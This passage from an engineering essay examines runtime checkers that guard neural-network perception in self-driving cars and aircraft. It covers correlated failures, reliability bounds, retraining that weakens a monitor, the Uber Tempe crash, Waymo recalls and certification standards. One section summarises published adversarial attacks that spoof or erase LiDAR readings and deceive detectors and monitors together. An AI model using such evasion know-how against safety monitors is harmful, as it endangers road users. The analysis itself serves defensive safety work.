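Developing the network and the checker separately doesn't ensure that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

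Even a long test may not reveal that programs fail together more often than they would if they were independent. Suppose each of three programs fails once in 100,000 hours, and the system fails when two fail together. If the programs were independent, the system would fail about three times in 10 billion hours. If it actually fails once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test will most likely still show no joint failure. Butler and Finelli warn that engineers might then conclude that the programs are independent and underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 300.

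### A checker that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying the probabilities is valid. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can shut down the reactor. The main system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. It was instead required to fail on no more than one in a thousand demands. The second system was hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have had no design faults.

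Call the main system A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument has three steps:

1. The whole system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect, because a perfect B would shut down the reactor.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
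3. The probability that the whole system fails is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect, which is p_A × p_B.

The third step requires independence. Suppose 100 teams each build a simple system by the same careful process, and one of the systems has a fault. The power station installs one at random as B. The chance that B is faulty is 1%, and this doesn't change when a difficult demand arrives and A fails, because B either had the fault from the start or didn't. But the chance that B fails on a particular demand may be higher when the demand is difficult.

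Perfection here means that B never has a critical failure, however long it runs. B can meet its specification and still not be perfect, because the specification may be wrong. A valid proof is therefore evidence of perfection but doesn't guarantee it. A single failure in final testing disproves the claim, and Littlewood and Rushby say that B must then be replaced entirely. They leave out failures caused by hardware breaking or wearing out, which engineers can add to the calculation separately.

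Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and doubts about them may be connected. If A fails unexpectedly in a test, an assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood what both systems had to do. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C for mistakes that affect both, and assume that the system certainly fails if there is such a mistake. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

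where P_A and P_B are the assessor's estimates if there is no such mistake. With C = 10^-5, P_A = 10^-3 and P_B = 10^-2, the result is about 2 × 10^-5. If better engineering reduces P_A and P_B to 10^-4 each, their product falls by a factor of a thousand, but the total only falls to about 10^-5. The doubt about shared mistakes is then nearly the whole risk. British nuclear guidance recommends claiming no less than 10^-5 for such causes.

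Another method avoids setting aside C. Littlewood and Rushby summarise a result from Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 10^-4 and 90% confident that p_B is, they can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10^-8. This leaves up to a 15% chance that the failure probability is higher, and the result doesn't limit how much higher.

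### Perfect code and an imperfect sensor

A nuclear shutdown system waits for a demand, while a perception network works continuously. Littlewood and Rushby adapt the bound to this kind of system, with a checker that raises an alarm when the main part behaves unsafely:

rate of undetected failures ≤ M + F_A × P_B

F_A is the network's failure rate, P_B is the probability that the checker is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures caused by anything the two share, such as a sensor. Suppose F_A is 10^-5 an hour and P_B is one in a thousand, so their product is 10^-8. If a shared cause produces one extra undetected failure for every hundred ordinary network errors, M is 10^-7, and adding the product gives a total of 1.1 × 10^-7 an hour. Reducing P_B tenfold would lower the total by only 8%.

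A LiDAR checker's program and geometry can be called perfect. Bansal and colleagues' theorem, for example, is good evidence that the first stage of their algorithm finds every obstacle that meets certain conditions, but it can't show that the laser pulses will return from a particular obstacle in fog. Littlewood and Rushby say such a condition can't be called perfect, because it holds better in some situations than in others. Engineers have to measure how often it holds, and it can fail when the network does.

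A monitor can work exactly as its designers specified and still misclassify correct data as faulty, if the condition it checks is a poor indicator of a fault. The investigation of American Airlines Flight 903 illustrates this. In May 1997 the aircraft, an Airbus A300, went into a series of stalls and rolled faster than 40 degrees per second. A monitor treated any roll rate above that threshold as a sign of faulty data and reset part of the electronics, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

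Attempts to avoid false alarms can also create a shared cause of failure. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A faulty computer was not passing its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft ignored its low-fuel alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers added this rule to prevent false alarms. The rule made the alarm depend on the aircraft detecting failures in the same computers that the alarm was meant to check.

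A full calculation includes false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby multiply the rate of undetected failures by the harm each one causes, do the same for false alarms, and add the results. Suppose a checker prevents one crash every million hours but stops the car unnecessarily once every thousand hours. If more than one in a thousand of these stops causes an equally bad crash, the car would be safer without the checker.

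### When a better network leaves the harder failures

Retraining the network can change the share of its errors that the checker misses, even if the checker stays the same. For example, retraining may remove errors that the checker is good at catching and leave those it tends to miss.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, used a driving simulator to test how often a network and its monitor fail together. A neural network drove the car, and the monitor, a conventional LiDAR program, could apply the emergency brake. They saved the network at five stages of its training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor. They then replayed the runs and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before each crash.

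The table compares the second and fifth versions in traffic with twice the usual number of vehicles.

| | Version 2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

Further training cut the network's crash rate without the monitor by 26%, but the monitored car crashed 18% more often because the share of crashes that the monitor failed to prevent rose from 25% to 40%.

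In ordinary traffic, the monitor's success rate fell from 76% to 57%, and the monitored car became slightly less safe. An engineer who measured the monitor with version 2 and assumed it would work equally well with version 5 would have underestimated the crash rate by an average of 39% across the four traffic levels.

These cars crashed every few kilometres, so the figures are weak evidence about a mature product. Terrosi and colleagues present them as proof that the effect can occur, without claiming it is common. Version 1 was so bad that the monitored car was safer with version 5 at every traffic level. The test also left out crashes caused by false alarms.

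The result means that the checker's measured success rate does not carry over when a manufacturer retrains its network. A proof that the checker catches every dangerous command still holds, as does an estimate of the probability that the checker is perfect. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must test the network and checker together after every change. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) suggests measuring how much safety the checker adds to this particular network, how much hazard remains, and how much useful operation is lost.

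This method evaluates the network and its monitor as a single system, so its results apply only to the pair the engineers tested.

### Causes that the two parts share

Fog is a shared cause of failure because it affects cameras and LiDAR alike. The car can reduce this risk by treating fog as outside its operating conditions and stopping when it detects it. In the earlier example, 1% of driving took place in fog and the system failed 9 × 10^-7 times an hour. If the car detects 95% of foggy periods and stops safely, the rate falls to about 4.5 × 10^-8. To achieve the same by improving the checker, engineers would have to cut its misses in fog from 9% to less than half a percent. The calculation assumes that the fog detector is no worse in the most dangerous fog than in other fog.

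A shared sensor links the failures of the network and the checker more directly. If both use the same LiDAR, mud on its window can hide a truck from both. Shared software that prepares the sensor's data can have the same effect. Littlewood and Rushby cite a 2008 accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a poor algorithm for removing false spikes from sensor data. They note that such processing can be a single point of failure even when the programs that use the data are different.

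The network and the checker fail together less often when they use different kinds of sensor. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the example of a monitor that compares a distance measured by LiDAR with one from a stereo camera. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls multiple kinds of sensor indispensable and says cameras alone "aren't enough". But using two sensors doesn't justify multiplying their failure rates to estimate how often both fail, because a dark, low obstacle in heavy rain may be hard for both to detect.

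Two networks that share no hardware can still fail together if their training data has the same gaps. If neither was trained on images of overturned trucks, both may miss one, even if different teams designed them. A detector of unfamiliar images might help, but it learns what is familiar from the same data and may accept the truck too. A checker with no learned parts avoids this problem, but its designers can still share assumptions with the network's developers, such as how low an obstacle must be before it can be ignored.

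Engineers can look for these links by recording the conditions in which each network error occurs and measuring how often the checker misses errors in each condition. In the fog example, this would reveal the 9% that the overall figure of 0.1% hides. The method works only for conditions that the engineers thought to record.

### Attackers

An attacker can make the network and the checker fail together by searching for inputs that defeat both, so the rate at which they fail together by accident is a poor guide to the risk. Suppose an attacker has a copy of the system and many inputs that deceive the network, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of getting past the checker. After trying 3,000 of them, the attacker has a 95% chance of having found at least one that gets past the checker too.

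Attackers can add false LiDAR readings or suppress real ones. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao, Xiao and colleagues succeeded in about 75% of their attempts to make a detector report a nonexistent obstacle. In simulation, such false obstacles made a moving car brake hard and kept a waiting car from setting off. *You Can't See Me* (2023) reports a 92.7% success rate at removing at least 90% of the readings from a chosen obstacle in tests with a moving vehicle.

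Using two kinds of sensor doesn't necessarily prevent an attack. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) describes physical objects designed to evade systems that combine cameras and lidar, with a success rate above 90%. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors of suspicious images and, for each one, found inputs that deceived both the detector and the classifier.

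Some defences work well against the attacks their designers tested. A solid object blocks the laser, so there should be no readings from directly behind it. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) used this to recognise false obstacles, cutting the average success rate of its attacks from about 80% to 5.5%. A detector redesigned to use the same physical evidence reduced the rate to 2.3%. However, the later attack that removed readings also got past two existing defences.

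Signing sensor data doesn't stop these attacks, because the LiDAR signs readings of whatever light it receives. The effect of missing readings depends on the checker. The theorem about Bansal and colleagues' algorithm assumes that every beam hitting a solid surface returns, so the guarantee no longer covers a truck if an attacker removes its readings. Jackson and colleagues' certificate requires readings across the whole lane, so the same attack would leave a gap and the car would stop. This prevents a collision with the truck but gives the attacker a way to stop the car.

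Requiring two sensors to agree before the car brakes makes it harder for an attacker to force a needless stop, but easier to hide an obstacle. Suppose each sensor independently misses 1% of obstacles. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, the car misses 0.01% of obstacles, but an attacker can stop it by deceiving one sensor. If both must agree, the attacker has to deceive both to stop the car. However, the car then misses about 2% of obstacles even without an attack, and an attacker can hide a truck by deceiving only one sensor.

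## Use in vehicles and acceptance by regulators

Waymo and NVIDIA both describe driving systems in which a second program can overrule a large neural network, so some form of runtime assurance is already in use on public roads. Most of the public information comes from the companies themselves. Neither has published enough about its checker's inputs for an outside engineer to judge whether the checker would catch an obstacle the network misses.

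### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a December 2025 blog post, outlines the design of the company's driving system. One component combines camera, LiDAR and radar data into a list of objects and other descriptions of the scene. A second component, trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets rare scenes in the camera images, such as a burning vehicle ahead. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to propose trajectories for the car. A separate onboard layer verifies these trajectories.

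In August 2026, Waymo added that this layer checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path risks a collision. The checker in Sha's Simplex has the same role, but it was simple enough to verify. Waymo calls its layer "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so it is probably at least partly learned. The company has published no proof about it.

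Waymo calls the layer independent but hasn't listed the layer's inputs. The December post suggests two: structured descriptions, such as the list of objects, which Waymo says make safety validation possible while the car is driving, and the "signals for trajectory validation" produced by the decoder that proposes the trajectories. If the layer learns about obstacles only from these sources, a truck that the first component misses will be absent from both the plan and the check. The layer could still reject a path that passes too close to a detected truck, or a speed too high for a bend. Raw LiDAR readings would also let it look for missed obstacles, but Waymo hasn't said whether the layer receives those readings.

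Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, defended the design in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). He said that Waymo had tried end-to-end systems, in which a single network turns raw sensor data into steering commands, and found that on their own they "are not able to meet our safety bar" at the scale of its service. He argued that even the best models hallucinate, and that a car can't reload and try again. Waymo hasn't published the test results behind this conclusion. Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo recommends favour a company with its long head start.

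Waymo bases its safety case on more than the runtime assurance layer. Its *Safe to Deploy* describes twelve criteria for deciding whether the cars are ready, and says that no single metric or method is enough. Waymo repeats this analysis before deploying a safety-relevant software update. Under the substitution argument, a manufacturer could retrain its network without repeating the safety proof, but Waymo doesn't claim this benefit.

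### NVIDIA's two driving systems

NVIDIA says that an end-to-end model does the core driving in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, while a "parallel classical safety stack" (a complete set of driving programs) adds redundancy and guardrails. According to NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as reported in TechInformed's *CES 2026* (2026), a "policy and safety evaluator" hands over to the simpler classical stack when it is "not very confident".

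The evaluator's effectiveness depends on how it calculates confidence, which NVIDIA hasn't explained. If the score comes from the driving model, it might stay high when the model misses a truck. Comparing the model's path with obstacles that the classical stack had found separately would offer better protection.

It also isn't clear how much of the classical stack is learned. TechInformed calls it rules-based, but a stack with hand-written driving rules usually still uses neural networks to detect objects. If both stacks use networks trained on similar images, they may fail to detect the same unusual vehicle.

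The driving model belongs to a family called Alpamayo. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* describes a version for researchers that has 10 billion weights, takes video as input and shows its reasoning. This reasoning may help engineers find mistakes, but it isn't the kind of evidence that certified control requires, because a model that overlooks a truck may also write that the lane is clear.

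Unlike an emergency brake, a second driving stack can keep the car moving on a motorway where stopping would be dangerous. But it needs far more perception than a checker that only detects obstacles, and is correspondingly harder to verify. In the CLA, the driver must also supervise the system and take over when necessary.

NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions "independent safety checks" on Alpamayo and development processes certified by TÜV SÜD, a German testing company. The certification is evidence that engineers worked carefully, but it doesn't establish how many missed obstacles the checks would catch, and NVIDIA offers no proof of that number.

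### The case for a single network

Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies developing end-to-end systems. They may still use a checker, as NVIDIA does with its end-to-end model. The public argument is mostly about whether to divide driving into separate perception and planning programs.

In October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's work on self-driving software, argued for a single network on the grounds that human values are hard to write down as rules and that nobody can define a good interface between perception and planning. One of his examples was a large puddle that a car can avoid by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. A driver would weigh the puddle against the risk of meeting another car, but a fixed rule against entering that lane would forbid the manoeuvre.

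This is a good argument against a checker that enforces many driving rules, because each rule will have exceptions and so cause false alarms. It is weaker against a checker that only prevents collisions, which could allow the manoeuvre as long as the oncoming lane was clear for far enough, without having to decide how bad it is to drive through a puddle.

### The Uber collision in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Uber had switched off the automatic emergency braking that came with the car, a Volvo. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation in 2019.

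The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her.

| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted position |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | Outside the car's path |
| 5.2 s | Other | Outside the path |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Outside the path |
| 3.9 to 2.7 s | Alternating between vehicle and other | Outside the path |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Outside the path |
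| 1.5 s | Other | Partly in the path |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the pedestrian's previous positions, so it couldn't use them to work out that she was crossing the road. Uber's developers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour (19.7 metres per second). With braking at 7 metres per second squared, the limit Uber had set, it needed about 28 metres to stop. It was that far from Herzberg about 1.4 seconds before the impact, when the software still predicted that she would be only partly in its path. By the time the software detected the danger, the car could no longer stop before hitting her, though full braking would still have made the impact much slower.

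But the software didn't brake fully. Uber had programmed it to wait for one second after recognising an emergency, because the developers worried about false alarms. After that second, if full braking could no longer prevent the collision, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car only gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. The operator was looking at a phone, and the NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system.

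Volvo's emergency braking was closer to an independent checker, because it had its own radar and camera. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the car had no way to prioritize their braking commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations were Volvo's own, but they suggest the system would probably have saved her life.

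A checker that tracked occupied space without classifying it might also have braked in time, because the car had Herzberg's position for more than five seconds before the crash. It would have had to treat an object beside the lane as a possible danger. Perception Simplex does this, but in simulation it often stopped needlessly for obstacles in the next lane. Uber had introduced its one-second delay to avoid this kind of false alarm.

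After the crash, Uber removed the delay and changed its radar so that Volvo's braking could stay on while the software was driving.

### Waymo's freeway closures

Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven into closed freeway lanes, even after a software update intended to prevent this. Waymo described the earlier incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April 2026, six cars passed ramp closure signs in Phoenix and entered construction zones. On 18 May, seven more drove between traffic cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software in June and began to resume freeway operations on 25 June. According to *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026), passenger rides gradually returned in late July.

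The update made cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones higher priority, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. But eight more closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

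California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the department's reason, "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every market. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. The November recall covers 4,488 cars, and Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of the month.

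A checker that only prevents collisions would probably have approved the turn into a closed lane. If the gap between two cones is wide enough for the car and the lane beyond is empty, every LiDAR reading will indicate a clear path. But workers or machinery may be further along, where neither drivers nor workers expect traffic. The checker therefore needs a separate rule against entering closed lanes.

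Waymo's layer is supposed to check compliance with traffic laws, but the company hasn't said whether these checks cover freeway closures. In its July filing, Waymo said that its cars had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. These causes would call for different remedies. If a car had recognised the closure but still planned to enter, a checker with the right rule could have stopped it. But a checker that relied on the same perception as the car would have missed any closure the car failed to recognise.

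A map of planned closures would give the checker information that doesn't depend on the cameras, and Waymo's summer changes included better identification of planned construction zones. But a map can't include a closure that police have just set up. The checker also needs a safe action for a car already inside a closed area, because stopping might block construction vehicles and continuing might endanger workers. Waymo's changes allowed remote staff to help more in this situation.

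An earlier recall concerned a hazard that the car had apparently perceived. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that detected such flooding and slowed but did not stop. To prevent this, a checker would need a rule about water and a way to estimate its depth.

It is also hard to know when a problem is fixed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA is examining whether an update failed to make Waymo's cars stop for school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the cases occurred after Waymo reported that it had deployed the fix. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.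 This requirement applies to the whole car, so a separate checker would help meet it only as far as it improved the car's behaviour.

### What aviation rules allow

Aviation has long allowed a monitor to reduce the evidence required for the software it monitors. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software whose failure has no effect on safety. Developers can lower the level of a monitored function to the one that would apply if the function simply stopped working. There are three conditions:

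- The monitor must meet the level required by the worst failure of the function.
- It must detect the faults it is meant to detect under all necessary conditions.
- A failure that causes the hazard must not also disable the monitor.

Suppose wrong steering commands could cause a catastrophe, but losing automatic steering only means that the pilot has to steer. The steering software would need level A on its own, but might need only level D if a level A monitor disconnects it when necessary. For a perception network, the hardest condition to meet is showing that the monitor detects dangerous errors in fog as well as in clear air.

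ASTM F3269 applies the same principle to functions too complex for the usual methods. ASTM International, a standards organisation, published it for drones in 2017 and extended it to other aircraft in 2021. Collins Aerospace based its taxiing checker on it. The standard lets a complex function operate with less assurance if trusted components limit what it can do. These components include a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. Developers must assure them to a level that matches the hazard and show that the monitor's input data are good enough. A list of obstacles from an unproved network would be hard to justify as an input. Following F3269 doesn't guarantee approval, because the aviation authority must still accept the method for the aircraft in question.

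The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious and requires evidence about the network itself even when a runtime monitor is used. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Applicants must first provide evidence about the data, the training and the finished model. They then consider whether the remaining risk calls for further protection, such as a monitor on the output and a conventional backup.

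The concept paper also says that applicants should not lower the assurance level of items within a machine-learning component. EASA expected to limit approvals at the two highest software levels until it had more experience. This rules out the simplest form of the substitution argument, in which a verified checker makes evidence about the network unnecessary. In November 2025, EASA began to turn its guidance into formal rules with NPA 2025-07, a consultation document that doesn't give applicants a right to approval.

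ARP6983/ED-324 is a joint project of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE on how to develop machine-learning components for aviation. It concerns models trained in advance that do not learn in flight. The assurance level a component requires depends on its role in the whole system, which engineers analyse earlier under separate aviation standards. A runtime checker could therefore affect that level, if the authority accepts the argument. Developers would still have to justify the data, the training and the model at the resulting level. The checker needs its own evidence under the standards for ordinary software, or under ARP6983/ED-324 if it is learned.

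The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from those that continue to learn in operation, and recommends starting with lower-risk uses. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods, so it doesn't allow a checker to lower the assurance required of a network. An applicant has to agree on a method with the agency.

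### What the road-vehicle standards require

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect. The standards discussed here are generally voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

ISO 26262, which deals with electronic and software faults in cars, has the clearest rule about dividing safety requirements between two components. It ranks requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers can divide a level D requirement between two sufficiently independent components. One option is to hold one component to the full level D requirement and the other only to ordinary quality management. For example, a level D emergency brake could guard a driving program that has no safety rating. The engineers must show that no shared cause is likely to disable both.

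But a network can miss a truck while working as its developers built it, without a fault in the sense of ISO 26262. ISO 21448 covers such hazards, which come from limits in a system's performance or gaps in its specification. It has no integrity levels that a checker could lower. Developers look for situations in which the system behaves dangerously, change the design, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The changes can include adding a checker or restricting operating conditions, such as keeping the car off freeways. Developers have to test whether the checker works in the known dangerous situations, look for situations they haven't thought of, and consider the hazards the checker creates, such as needless braking.

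ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends these two standards to AI in road vehicles. It lets developers take the surrounding system into account when they set safety requirements for a network, so a good checker can lower those requirements. It doesn't fix the amount by which a checker lowers them. Developers need evidence that the checker covers the network's errors and that the two are unlikely to fail together, as well as evidence about the network's data and training.

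UL 4600, a US standard for evaluating autonomous products, relies mainly on the safety case and lets the manufacturer choose the design. A manufacturer could argue that a checker makes some network errors harmless, and then offer less evidence about those errors. It would have to support every assumption in that argument, including those about the checker's coverage, its independence and the safety of its fallback. UL 4600 also calls for measurements during operation that can reveal when an assumption is wrong. For example, if a safety case assumed that the manufacturer's cars stay out of closed lanes, the manufacturer would have to count the times they entered one and revise the argument if there were too many.
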